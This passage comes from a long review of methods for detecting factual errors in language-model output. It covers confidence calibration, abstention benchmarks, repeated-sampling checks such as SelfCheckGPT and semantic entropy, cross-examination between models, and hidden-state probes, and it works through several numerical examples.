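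A model's Brier score depends both on how many questions it answers correctly and on how well it recognizes when it is likely to be wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 82.7% of the questions right. If it had stated 82.7% confidence every time, its score would have been 0.143. Its actual score was better, so its confidence must have been higher on right answers than on wrong ones. Some of that difference may come from the kiosk-type questions, since fairly obviously nobody could answer them from memory.

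More recent models still have trouble judging their own answers. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of 90 to 100% for almost all of its answers, while Claude Fable 5's confidence varied more. If the percentage hardly varies, a checker can't use it to decide which answers to look up. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), models guessed an author's age from their writing. For five of six models, confidence was either unrelated to correctness or higher when the model was wrong. This is an odd task, though, and it may not tell us much about factual claims.

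*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) tested a much harder task. The researchers had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. It stated a probability of success for each before trying. The researchers removed 13 conjectures that were unclear, flawed or already solved. For the remaining 87, the average stated probability was 61.7%, and the model solved nine, or 10.3%.

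The model's scores still separated the problems it solved from those it didn't fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.714. It solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75% chance of success, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could use these scores to choose where to start, but not to estimate the chance of success. However, there were only nine successes, and several came from closely related problems. The selection of problems may also have exaggerated the overconfidence, because a model that picks the problems it rates as most solvable will tend to pick those whose difficulty it has underestimated.

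### Spotting false sentences and knowing when to ask for help

*Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida, 2025) asked models for a yes-or-no verdict rather than a probability. The study started with 26,803 sentences from a dataset of facts. A model paraphrased each sentence and changed one detail to make it false. In a sentence about Paul Mounsey, for example, it changed "a musician from Scotland" to "a musician from Ireland". The same model then read the true and false sentences and said whether each contained misinformation.

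GPT-3.5 Turbo caught only 21.9% of its false sentences when it answered directly. When it reasoned step by step first, it caught 58.2%, leaving a false acceptance rate of about 42%. GPT-4 Turbo improved almost as much, from 23.3% to 58.4%, and Llama 3.1 went from 52.4% to 68.5%. Part of the gain came from the models being readier to call any sentence false. The figures for GPT-3.5 Turbo imply that it wrongly flagged about 4% of true sentences without the reasoning and 11% with it.

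How many false sentences GPT-3.5 Turbo caught also depended on the subject. With reasoning, it found more than 80% of those about geography and companies, but less than 40% of those about people and entertainment. It did better when the Wikipedia pages for the people and things in the sentence had more readers. As with the invented news stories in the previous section, the models had less trouble with well-known subjects.

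But the models wrote these errors on request. To test whether the errors were realistic, Kadotani and colleagues blanked out the false detail and had a model fill it in. The model produced the same false detail only 3.17% of the time. Kadotani and colleagues consider this good evidence that the errors are realistic, since chance would give about 0.8%, but it also means the model would rarely have made these particular mistakes on its own. The errors it does make on its own could well be harder for it to detect.

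In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026), a model had to choose, before attempting a question, whether to solve it or pass it to a stronger system. To find out which choice was right, the researchers had the model answer each question five times. The model counted as able to solve a maths question if at least one of its five answers was correct. For multiple-choice science questions, where guessing is easier, it needed at least three.

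The experiment covered six small, downloadable models from the Qwen3 and OLMo2 families and scored their decisions by macro F1. Without training, the four Qwen3 models scored between 0.49 and 0.53 on maths. Those scores are only a little better than having no self-assessment, since a model that can solve 82% of the questions and always chooses to try would score 0.45. The OLMo2 models began higher, at 0.67 and 0.74.

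Yang and colleagues then trained the models with reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for each right decision and −1 for each wrong one. This raised the maths scores to 0.75–0.89 and the science scores from 0.42–0.55 to 0.57–0.69. So reinforcement learning, which can damage calibration, can also improve self-assessment if it rewards self-assessment.

Training the models to copy the correct decisions worked less well. The simplest version cut their maths performance to about a third of its original level on average, and their science performance to about a fifth. Reinforcement learning left both more or less intact. In another version, a stronger model wrote explanations for the decisions to be copied. After this training, Qwen3-4B chose to solve 82.4% of the maths questions, almost exactly the 81.8% it could solve, but it had not learned to tell which ones those were. Only 79.0% of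 its decisions were right, compared with the 81.8% it would have got right by trying every question.

On the same questions, the version of Qwen3-4B trained with reinforcement learning scored 0.80, compared with 0.78 for measuring agreement among five full answers and 0.76 for taking the lowest token probability in one answer. The trained model's advantage is small, and its training required graded questions, which the other two methods don't need. But it used only about 151 tokens per question and could decide before writing any answer.

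### Acting on doubt

A model can have a good signal that its answer may be wrong and still answer confidently. Suppose its best answer has a 30% chance of being right. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", the model should guess. If the test instead deducts a point for a wrong answer, the same guess loses 0.4 points on average, so the model should say "I don't know". Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, argues that grading without a penalty for wrong answers encourages companies to train models that attempt every question.

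Its AA-Omniscience test therefore penalises wrong answers. The current version has 3,000 factual questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, and a model may decline to answer any of them. What the company calls the hallucination rate is the share of questions a model guessed on, out of those that it didn't answer correctly:

rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + questions declined)

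Leading models differ widely in how often they guess on such questions. GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of them and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol on 55%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). The October figures in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) were 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

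The rate can't show that Gemini 4 Argon is the best at distinguishing questions it can answer from those it can't. The table shows three ways that a hypothetical model might behave if it would get 60 of 100 questions right when answering them all.

| Behaviour | Right | Wrong | Declined | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 60 | 40 | 0 | 100% |
| Declines half the questions at random | 30 | 20 | 50 | 29% |
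| Declines 30 it would get wrong and 5 it would get right | 55 | 10 | 35 | 22% |

A model can lower the rate from 100% to 29% by declining questions at random, which takes no self-knowledge. Declining mostly questions it would have gotten wrong lowers the rate only a little further, to 22%. The rate doesn't show how many correct answers the model withheld. To measure that, a tester would have to make the model answer the questions it declined and check whether it is right less often on those than on the questions it chose to answer.

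In Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, the lowest guessing rate, 1%, belongs to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that presumably declines to answer almost every question. In older results from *AA-Omniscience* (2025), GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a guessing rate of 81%, while Claude 4.5 Haiku had 16% and 26%. These figures imply that when the models gave an answer, GPT-5 was right about 44% of the time and Haiku about 42%. Haiku guessed far less, but the answers it gave were no more reliable.

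A change between versions can be more informative. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra with no loss of accuracy. If the newer model had simply declined more questions at random, it should have lost some right answers, though it may also know more than the older one, which would make up for such losses.

### Asking about someone else's answer

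The P(True) procedure doesn't depend on who wrote the answer. Kadavath and colleagues applied it to ready-made multiple-choice options before the models' own answers, and they note that a model usually has no explicit way to distinguish text it wrote from text it received from somebody else. A good AUROC on a model's own answers therefore doesn't show that having written them helped the model judge them.

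Some researchers expected a model's own answers to be harder for it to judge, since those answers were already plausible enough for it to generate. In one experiment, models of every size judged answers from models of every size. Larger models were better judges, and answers from smaller models were always easier to judge. The largest model therefore did worse on its own answers than on those of the smaller models. This doesn't prove that a model judges answers less accurately because it wrote them, since small models may make more obvious mistakes.

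P(True) requires the question, which a checker doesn't have when it is given only an isolated sentence. But a different model could compute its own P(True) from the same question and answer. The brainstormed answers have to come from the model that wrote the original answer, but any model can then use them.

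## Sampling a model repeatedly to find its errors

P(True) improved when Kadavath and colleagues showed the model several of its own answers, probably because those answers indicated whether the model often gave the proposed answer. A checker can measure this directly by asking the model the same question several times and comparing the answers. They should be much the same if the model has learned the fact, and differ if it is guessing.

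### SelfCheckGPT

In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) applied this idea to whole passages. They had GPT-3 write 238 short Wikipedia-style articles, mostly about people, then labelled the 1,908 sentences by hand and found only 27% accurate. GPT-3 then wrote 20 more articles from each prompt at a temperature of 1. For each sentence of the original article, ChatGPT judged whether each of the 20 new articles supported it. The sentence's score is the share of new articles that didn't support it. If an article gives a politician's birthplace as Leeds and only 4 of the 20 others support this, the sentence scores 0.8 and is probably false.

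The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision as the checker flags more sentences. Guessing would score 73 out of 100 at finding inaccurate sentences, because 73% of the sentences were inaccurate. SelfCheckGPT scored 93, and the best measure using GPT-3's own token probabilities scored 88. Guessing would score 27 at finding accurate sentences, where SelfCheckGPT scored 67 and the best token-probability measure scored 54.

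Manakul and colleagues also tried replacing the 20 samples with the first paragraph of the real Wikipedia article. This raised the score for accurate sentences to 73 but hardly changed the score for inaccurate ones. So the samples worked about as well as a short reference text for finding errors, and they required no lookup. But one paragraph contains limited evidence, and a full search could well have done better.

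### Semantic entropy

A model can give the same answer in many different words. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) therefore measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies. In the main experiments, a model answers each question ten times. A second model then groups two answers together if each implies the other in the context of the question. "Paris" and "It's Paris" go in one group if the question is about the capital of France.

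The checker then computes the entropy of the groups, a standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is:

SE = −Σ_c p_c ln p_c

where p_c is the probability of group c. If the checker can see token probabilities, it gets p_c by adding up the probabilities of the answers in the group and rescaling so that all the groups sum to 1. If it can't, it uses the share of answers that fall in the group, which Farquhar and colleagues found works about as well.

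One of their examples is a question about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. The model sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, G12D. Suppose that seven of ten answers say G12C, two say G12D and one says something else. The semantic entropy is

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats

Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Ten answers with ten different meanings would have an entropy of ln 10, or about 2.30 nats. If the answers all have the same meaning, the entropy is 0, whether all ten are G12C or all ten are G12D. The checker flags any question whose entropy is above a chosen cut-off.

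The grouping can go wrong. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and some answers were "1998" while others were "1 October 1998". The program treated these as different meanings, so it flagged a correct answer.

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.790. P(True), with worked examples and brainstormed answers in the prompt, averaged 0.698, and a classifier trained on the models' hidden states averaged 0.687. The models were 2023 versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral with 7 to 70 billion parameters. P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so its disadvantage may be smaller on today's models.

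### Later tests

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) questions such results, pointing out that many studies judged answers by counting the words they shared with a reference answer, which penalises long answers even if they are right. When a language model did the grading instead, the scores of several detection methods fell sharply. Semantic entropy held up better than the others, with an average AUROC of 0.760 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.712 for Mistral 7B.

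But wrong answers also tended to be longer. With worked examples in the prompt, the average length of the sampled answers predicted errors nearly as well as semantic entropy did, scoring 0.721 and 0.713 for the two models, compared with 0.773 and 0.732 for semantic entropy.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, are more pessimistic. They tested 22 detection methods on 12 models and found that flaws in popular test sets let a simple measure of text similarity score almost perfectly. Once they controlled for those flaws, most established methods did little better than guessing, and only two probes trained on hidden states consistently did better. However, *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) found semantic entropy to be the strongest single method on trivia and biomedical questions, although every method did much worse on a set of medical questions.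 How well sampling works evidently depends a lot on the questions and on how researchers grade the answers.

Repeated sampling also takes a fair amount of compute, but *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes a statistical estimate of semantic entropy that achieves the same performance with 41% fewer samples on average.

### Why the samples should come from the author

SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy both need the prompt and the model that responded to it, but neither requires that model to judge itself. ChatGPT was slightly better than GPT-3 at comparing GPT-3's articles with four samples per article (its scores had a 0.76 correlation with human ratings, against 0.73 for GPT-3's). The benefit comes from access to samples from the model that wrote the text, and anyone who can query that model can get them.

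Disagreement among a model's samples means something different when the model didn't write the claim being checked. If a model gives a stranger's birthday as 3 May, then gives nine other dates on nine further tries, the first answer was evidently a guess, and a guessed birthday is almost always wrong. But if the sentence "her birthday is 3 May" comes from a web page, and the same model gives ten different dates when asked ten times, the disagreement shows that the model can't reliably recall the date, while the person who wrote the page may have known it.

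In a related test, Manakul and colleagues used other models' token probabilities in place of GPT-3's. LLaMA-30B's probabilities scored 43 at best for picking out GPT-3's accurate sentences, compared with 54 for GPT-3's own, and some other models did little better than guessing. The gap may reflect differences in style rather than better information in GPT-3 about its own errors. Manakul and colleagues note that models have different writing habits, so one model may assign a low probability to another's wording even if the facts are right.

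### Turning a stray claim into questions

A checker without the original prompt can write questions that the claim would answer. Farquhar and colleagues do this for long passages, because resampling a whole paragraph can produce different facts in a different order. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and split them into 150 claims, 45 of which were false. For each claim, GPT-4 wrote six questions and answered each one three times. The checker computed the semantic entropy of the three answers plus the original claim, then averaged it over the six questions. This found false claims better than P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. Most mistakes came from poorly aimed questions, even though GPT-4 had the preceding text when writing them, which a checker given only a stray claim would not have.

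Entropy is also a poor score for stray claims. One of the invented news stories falsely states that Aryna Sabalenka won the 2024 Australian Open final on 20 January. Suppose a checker asks a model three times for the date of the final and scores the answers together with the claim's own date. If the model says 27 January every time, the four dates split three to one and the entropy is 0.56. If it gives three different wrong dates, none of them 20 January, the entropy is ln 4, or 1.39. The first result is much better evidence that the claim is false, but it gets the lower score. It would be better to count how often the answers contradict the claim.

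Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023), in *LM vs LM*, look for contradictions through something like a cross-examination. An "examiner" model receives a claim and writes questions about it for the "examinee", the model that made the claim. After reading the answers, the examiner can ask follow-up questions before it declares the claim correct or incorrect. In one example, the claim is that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. When asked who the god of marriage is, the examinee answers Hymenaeus, and the examiner rejects the claim. An examination took six or seven questions on average.

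The examiner and examinee can be the same model with different instructions. When ChatGPT was used for both roles and a majority of three examinations decided each case, this method caught 81% of its false claims on the trivia dataset TriviaQA. Asking ChatGPT whether it was sure caught only 18%.

Cohen and colleagues also examined false answers that they had ChatGPT write on purpose, such as "Fontenay is located in the beautiful country of Antarctica". These are closer to arbitrary claims, since they aren't what the model would normally answer. The table shows the share of false claims that ChatGPT rejected.

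| Question set | ChatGPT's genuine errors | Deliberate falsehoods |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 76% | 87% |
| TriviaQA | 81% | 99% |
| Natural Questions | 76% | 94% |
| PopQA | 84% | 94% |

The precision figures imply that ChatGPT rejected roughly 3 to 15% of its true claims, depending on the question set, so it did not get these results by rejecting everything.

The deliberate falsehoods were easier to catch on all four sets. This was partly because some were absurd, but probably more because ChatGPT could answer many of the questions correctly, whereas its genuine errors were all on questions it had just got wrong. A model can therefore check a false claim from elsewhere more easily than its own mistake, provided that it is reliable on the subject.

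Such an examination measures what the checking model reliably answers, not how sure the claim's author was. It fails when those answers are wrong but consistent with each other. For example, one claim was that an octahedron has eight vertices (it has six), and when asked for the number, the examinee again said eight. Cohen and colleagues looked at cases in which the examiner accepted a false claim. In about 80% of them, the examinee had given at least one wrong answer during the examination.

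### Errors that a model repeats

Farquhar and colleagues said from the start that semantic entropy detects only errors that vary from one try to the next, not misconceptions that a model has learned from its training data and repeats every time. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that Llama 3 8B gave identical answers in all ten tries for about 12% of its hallucinations on one set of questions. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, nearly half of the answers that a model repeats every time are wrong.

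Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied these errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They took the answer that a model gives at temperature 0, when it always picks the most probable token, and sampled 15 more at temperature 0.5. They classed a wrong first answer as a self-consistent error if all 15 others meant the same thing, and as an inconsistent error if at least one differed in meaning.

They counted both kinds of error in nine Qwen and Llama models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. On SciQ, a set of science questions, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Sampling therefore misses a larger share of the larger models' errors. For instance, if a small model makes 90 inconsistent and 10 self-consistent errors, and a large one makes 30 and 10, the self-consistent share rises from 10% to 25%.

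Tan and colleagues then tested four types of detector on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Each detector had to separate correct answers from inconsistent errors in one test and from self-consistent errors in another. These are the AUROCs on SciQ, averaged over the four models:

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.74 | 0.56 |
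| P(True) | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.85 | 0.46 |
| Probe on the model's hidden states | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| The same probe plus one on a second model | 0.92 | 0.84 |

Semantic entropy falls from the best of the three methods that need no training to worse than guessing on self-consistent errors. This follows almost directly from how these errors are defined. They don't vary across samples, so their entropy is about 0, and no correct answer can score lower. Suppose 80% of correct answers also have an entropy of 0 and the other 20% vary a little. When the checker compares correct answers with these errors, it ties on 80% of the pairs, which count as half, and gets the rest wrong, for an AUROC of 0.40.

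The drops for the other detectors are more informative, because a repeated error does not by definition have a high P(True) or hidden states that resemble those of a correct answer. P(True) did better on TriviaQA, averaging 0.72 on self-consistent errors, but that was still more than 0.1 lower than on inconsistent errors. The probe reached 0.78 on SciQ, so models do carry some information about their repeated errors, though almost none of it appears in their samples.

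How often errors repeat depends partly on the sampling temperature. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined wrong answers with an average token probability of at least 95%. For the chatbot version of Mistral 7B, resampling reproduced the same false answer in 68% of these cases at temperature 0.7 and 44% at temperature 1. *HACK* (2025) also found more high-certainty hallucinations at temperature 0.5 than at 1. A higher temperature can therefore expose some of these errors, but it also makes correct answers vary more.

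Huang and colleagues found that chatbot versions make several times as many of these high-confidence errors as the pretrained models they come from. This fits the earlier argument that rewarding right answers pushes probabilities toward certainty. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning* proposes instead rewarding a model for varying its answers when it is uncertain. This could help with errors where some uncertainty remains, but not with a falsehood the model has learned thoroughly.

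Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this also makes their errors more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared each of two Qwen3 models with its reasoning mode on and off, so the parameters were the same in both conditions. On 500 maths problems, two wrong answers to the same problem from the smaller model matched 51% of the time with reasoning and 38% without. The share was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons, across five sets of maths and multiple-choice questions.

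Agreement was still a good sign of correctness. On the maths problems, its AUROC for the smaller model was 0.918 with reasoning and 0.952 without. The models also made fewer errors with reasoning. On harder questions, agreement can be a much weaker sign of correctness. Althoubi cites an audit by Kaihua Ding in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the graduate-level science questions where more than 80% of its answers agreed. Some of that agreement came from the order of the answer options, since shuffling them changed many of the model's answers.

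The remedy that Tan and colleagues propose is to bring in a second model. It reads the question and the first model's answer, and a separate probe predicts from its hidden states whether the answer is wrong. The final score combines the two probes:

score = (1 − λ) × s_M + λ × s_V

where s_M is the score from the model that wrote the answer, s_V is the score from the second model, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight that worked best on a separate set of examples. As the table shows, this raised the average AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.78 to 0.84. It works because different models often repeat different errors. Only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error led Llama 3.1 70B to repeat the same one.

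In another test, on answers from Qwen2.5 7B, a probe on that model's own hidden states scored 0.825. A probe on Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.874, and combining the two gave 0.879. With Qwen2.5 72B as the second model, the best λ was 1, which ignores the hidden states of Qwen2.5 7B. The hidden states of Qwen2.5 7B helped more when the second model was small. Two 3-billion-parameter models each scored about 0.81 alone, and adding the Qwen2.5 7B probe raised their scores to 0.836 and 0.845.

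Going beyond self-checking in this way is necessary if the error leaves little trace in the model that made it. A model's answers are just as consistent when it is confidently wrong as when it is confidently right, so taking more samples from it can't separate the two cases. The second model adds outside knowledge, much as a search would. Its probe also doesn't need any signals from the author, so in principle it could check a person's answer to the same question.

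## Detecting false statements from a model's hidden states

The probes in Tan and colleagues' experiments caught many repeated errors that sampling missed. Other researchers have had one model read another's answers to test how much of what a probe detects depends on the model having written the text itself.

### How a probe works

To build a probe, researchers collect statements that they have labelled true or false, run a language model over each one, and save the hidden state from one layer, often at the last token. They then fit a logistic regression, which converts a hidden state h into a probability that the statement is false:

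p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w contains one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. Fitting means choosing w and b so that p is high for false statements and low for true ones. The language model stays the same. For example, if a hidden state had only two numbers, 2 and 1, with weights of 1.5 and −0.5, and b were −1, the sum would be 1.5 and p would be about 0.82. This classifier is called a linear probe because it only adds up weighted numbers before converting the sum to a probability.

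Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, so a probe can fit its training statements almost perfectly by using irrelevant patterns, such as the topic. Researchers therefore have to test it on new material. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes an early example from 2023, in which Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a probe on statements about five topics and tested it on a sixth. Their probe was a small neural network instead of a logistic regression. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) reports that the probe was right 71% of the time, while the model was right 53% of the time when given five worked examples and asked whether the statement was true.

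Azaria and Mitchell gave their models ready-made sentences to read, so a probe can get some information from text the model didn't write. INTRA, which Vazhentsev and colleagues propose for checking claims of any origin, also relies on such information. But the signal may be fragile. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tests probes on altered versions of the same statements and concludes that models' representations of truth rely on superficial resemblance.

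### Made-up names, dates and citations

Obeso and colleagues wanted a probe that works on long answers, where true and false details often appear in the same sentence. They focused on entities, such as names, dates and citations, because these occupy specific tokens. They had Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models answer thousands of questions that call for detailed answers, including requests for biographies, background on famous court cases, and research summaries with references.

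Claude Sonnet 4, the model that did the web searches, picked out the entities in each answer and labelled each one "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". Obeso and colleagues counted the last two as hallucinated, so a true but obscure detail could get the wrong label. A person who independently checked 50 entities agreed with Claude on 84% of them. The researchers also inserted 904 errors into reworded Wikipedia passages. Claude caught 729 of them (81%) and never listed the others as entities to check. It also wrongly flagged about 16% of the details that the researchers had not changed.

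The probe scores every token, and an entity's score is the highest among its tokens because the error may be in only one of them, such as the final "02" in "born in 2002". Obeso and colleagues also built a stronger version of the probe that adds small trainable components, called LoRA adapters, to the model's layers. The table shows AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens.

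| Test | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Trivia | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Maths problems | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The training data contained no maths problems and none of this test's medical dialogues, so the probes learned something that applies beyond it. They also did about equally well on dates, people, organisations and other types of entity, so they didn't just learn that models often invent certain types, such as citations.

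Semantic entropy may be at a disadvantage on long answers. Obeso and colleagues applied it to them by having the model continue the text ten times from just before each entity, and the continuations can easily mention different details that are all true. The linear probe's lead was less consistent on short answers. For the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, token entropy beat the linear probe on trivia (0.94 to 0.92), and semantic entropy about matched it on maths. The LoRA probe was still the best method on every test.

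Asking the models directly also worked much worse on long answers. When Obeso and colleagues asked the two Llama models whether a given sentence in their own answer contained a hallucination, the AUROC was 0.81 to 0.89 on trivia but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers. Training the models for this task helped only slightly.

The LoRA probe still makes many mistakes. At a cut-off that wrongly flags 10% of true entities, it catches about 72% of the hallucinated ones in Llama 3.3 70B's long factual answers. If 200 of 1,000 entities were hallucinated, it would flag about 145 of those and 80 true ones. Obeso and colleagues also used a probe to stop the model whenever a token's score was too high. On a set of hard factual questions, this reduced wrong answers from about 55 to 9 per 100 questions, but also reduced right answers from about 21 to 10.

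Adding LoRA adapters can change what the model writes. On their own, they lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on a general knowledge test from 70.9% to 63.4%. When Obeso and colleagues added a penalty for departing from the original model's token probabilities, the score rose to 71.2% and the probe lost almost no accuracy. Alternatively, a separate copy of the model can read the finished text, which leaves the writing model unchanged but takes extra computation.

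The separate reader doesn't have to be a copy of the same model, either.

### One model's probe on another model's text

Obeso and colleagues trained a LoRA probe for each of five models on that model's own answers, then tested each probe on the answers of all five. When a probe was tested on another model's answers, the probe's model read the question and answer as ordinary text. In most cases, the probe's AUROC on these answers was within 0.02 to 0.04 of its AUROC on its own model's answers.

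Using a larger model to read the text can make up for a loss of this size. On 224 answers by Llama 3.1 8B, a probe on that model scored 0.910 and a probe on Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.933. With labels from the stronger Claude Opus 4, the scores were 0.923 and 0.941. The larger model therefore raised the score by about 0.02, which is at the low end of what a probe usually loses by reading another model's text.

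Across the five models, probes on larger models did better regardless of which model wrote the answers, and answers by smaller models were easier to check. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a small model may not have learned some of the true facts in a larger model's answers, so its probe can't tell them from invented ones. The larger models' LoRA adapters also had more parameters, which may explain part of the advantage of probes on those models.

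A probe can also be trained on another model's answers. Obeso and colleagues trained probes on Mistral Small 24B using either Mistral's own answers or Llama 3.1 8B's, and the scores differed by no more than 0.02. This makes probes much more practical, because the expensive web searches don't have to be repeated for every new model.

An earlier experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) had Llama 2 13B write summaries, conversational replies, and restaurant descriptions from supplied information. They then ran the same texts through the 7B and 70B versions and trained probes on those models' hidden states. The probes showed no statistically significant difference in how well they found hallucinations.

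These probes had access to the question or source material as well as the answer, so the results don't show how well they would do on a sentence without that context. Most of the useful signal was still available to a model that read the text afterward. The remaining gap of 0.02 to 0.04 could come from privileged knowledge, differences in writing style, or the reading model having less knowledge. Ashuach and colleagues look for privileged knowledge with probes that are given only the question.

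### An observer that checks answers against a document

The probe in *Grounding Probes* uses only the outside observer's hidden states, averaged over the answer's tokens at a layer near the middle. The researchers trained it on 15,090 answers from the RAGTruth dataset and tested it on another 2,700. Six models, including GPT-4 and several versions of Llama 2, wrote the answers, and people marked every passage that the supplied documents didn't support.

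With four observers, the AUROC was between 0.879 and 0.894. The smallest observer, with 3 billion parameters, did nearly as well as the largest, with 14 billion. When the researchers instead asked the same observers whether any part of the answer was unsupported, the AUROC was only 0.418 to 0.728. The researchers used a single untuned prompt, so better prompting would probably narrow this gap.

Mixing the six authors also raises the scores. GPT-4 wrote something unsupported in 9% of its answers and Mistral 7B in 56%, so a probe could gain some accuracy just by recognising a weaker model's style. Within each author's answers, the 14-billion-parameter observer scored between 0.811 and 0.916, averaging 0.857. Leaving an author out of the training data lowered the score by at most about 0.02, though all six models date from 2023 and may resemble each other more than they resemble a current one.

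The paper doesn't compare the observer with a probe on the hidden states of the model that wrote the answers, a limitation listed in the paper. The results therefore don't show how much accuracy the observer loses without access to that model. The closest comparison is with ReDeEP, which uses the writing model's internal signals and scored 0.824 on answers by Llama 2 13B. The observer scored 0.916 on that model's answers, but unlike ReDeEP, it had learned from RAGTruth's human labels.

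Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, directly compare the hidden states of the model that wrote a text with those of another model reading it, on the harder task of finding the exact token where a hallucination begins. They report that the reader's hidden states can match or beat the writer's, even when the reader is the smaller model. But one of their three test sets has only 57 such tokens out of nearly 12,000, so small differences on that set mean little.

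*A Single Direction of Truth* (O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues, 2025) had already used observers, training linear probes on models that read a passage and a continuation from any source. The probes reached an F1 of up to 0.99 on news summaries with unsupported details, but at best 0.84 on short stories whose last sentence contradicts what came before, as when a bald character goes for a haircut.

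In all of this work on supplied documents, a "hallucination" is a statement that the document doesn't support, whether or not it's true. CH-Wang and colleagues give the example of a passage about a man who buys his wife a Nubian goat. A summary stating that the Nubian is a British breed counts as a hallucination because the passage doesn't mention the breed's origin, even though the statement is correct. An answer that repeats an error in the document doesn't count as a hallucination. An observer can find unsupported statements by comparing the output with the document, whereas Obeso and colleagues' probes have to rely on what the reading model learned in training.

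### Test sets that give away the answer

Hussain and Kantarcioglu examined six popular test sets. The main flaw they found is that four of the sets put both the correct answer and a false one in the prompt. The false answers are worded differently from the correct ones, so a detector can do well by learning that difference.

The paper's control, a simple measure of text similarity that never uses the model, scored 0.98 on HaluEval and between 0.69 and 0.89 on the other three sets. The paper's probe, DRIFT, which uses changes in the hidden state from one layer to the next, scored 0.96 on HaluEval. When the model wrote its answers freely instead, DRIFT's score fell to 0.62.

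Hidden states may still be useful. On HaluBench, which has no answers in its prompts, DRIFT and a version of Azaria and Mitchell's probe both scored 0.91 with Llama 3.3 70B and averaged 0.88 across 12 models. But the text control scored 0.77, so a good part of the result may come from wording even on this test.

Obeso and colleagues avoid the main flaw because their models wrote freely, with no reference answer in the prompt. But they don't compare their probes with a classifier that sees only the text and learns from the same labels. *Grounding Probes* includes a comparison close to this, with a small text classifier called LettuceDetect that was trained on the same RAGTruth answers. Its AUROC was 0.864, not far below the best observer's 0.894. Averaging the classifier's and the observer's scores raised the AUROC to 0.924, so the observer's hidden states add information that the text classifier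 misses.

RAGTruth is also where the two papers disagree most. Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that every method does little better than guessing on it, with AUROCs of 0.43 to 0.57, although their results table also lists a 0.39 and a 0.78. The most obvious explanation is the amount of data. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used 500 answers from RAGTruth, 400 for training and 100 for testing, while *Grounding Probes* used 15,090 for training alone. DRIFT has 49,164 weights to fit for Llama 3.3 70B, which is a lot for 400 examples. With only 100 test answers, the AUROC could also be off by 0.1 or so by chance. Their result is good evidence that probes need many labelled examples from the task at hand, but not that the hidden states lack the information.

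### Errors that look like knowledge

A larger training set might not help with all errors. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it has learned about the subject, not whether the result is true. For instance, text about Barack Obama often mentions Chicago, and a model can use this association to say correctly that he studied there or incorrectly that he was born there. If the model has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston and says that she was born in Portland, it is guessing, and its hidden states look different from those in the Obama cases.

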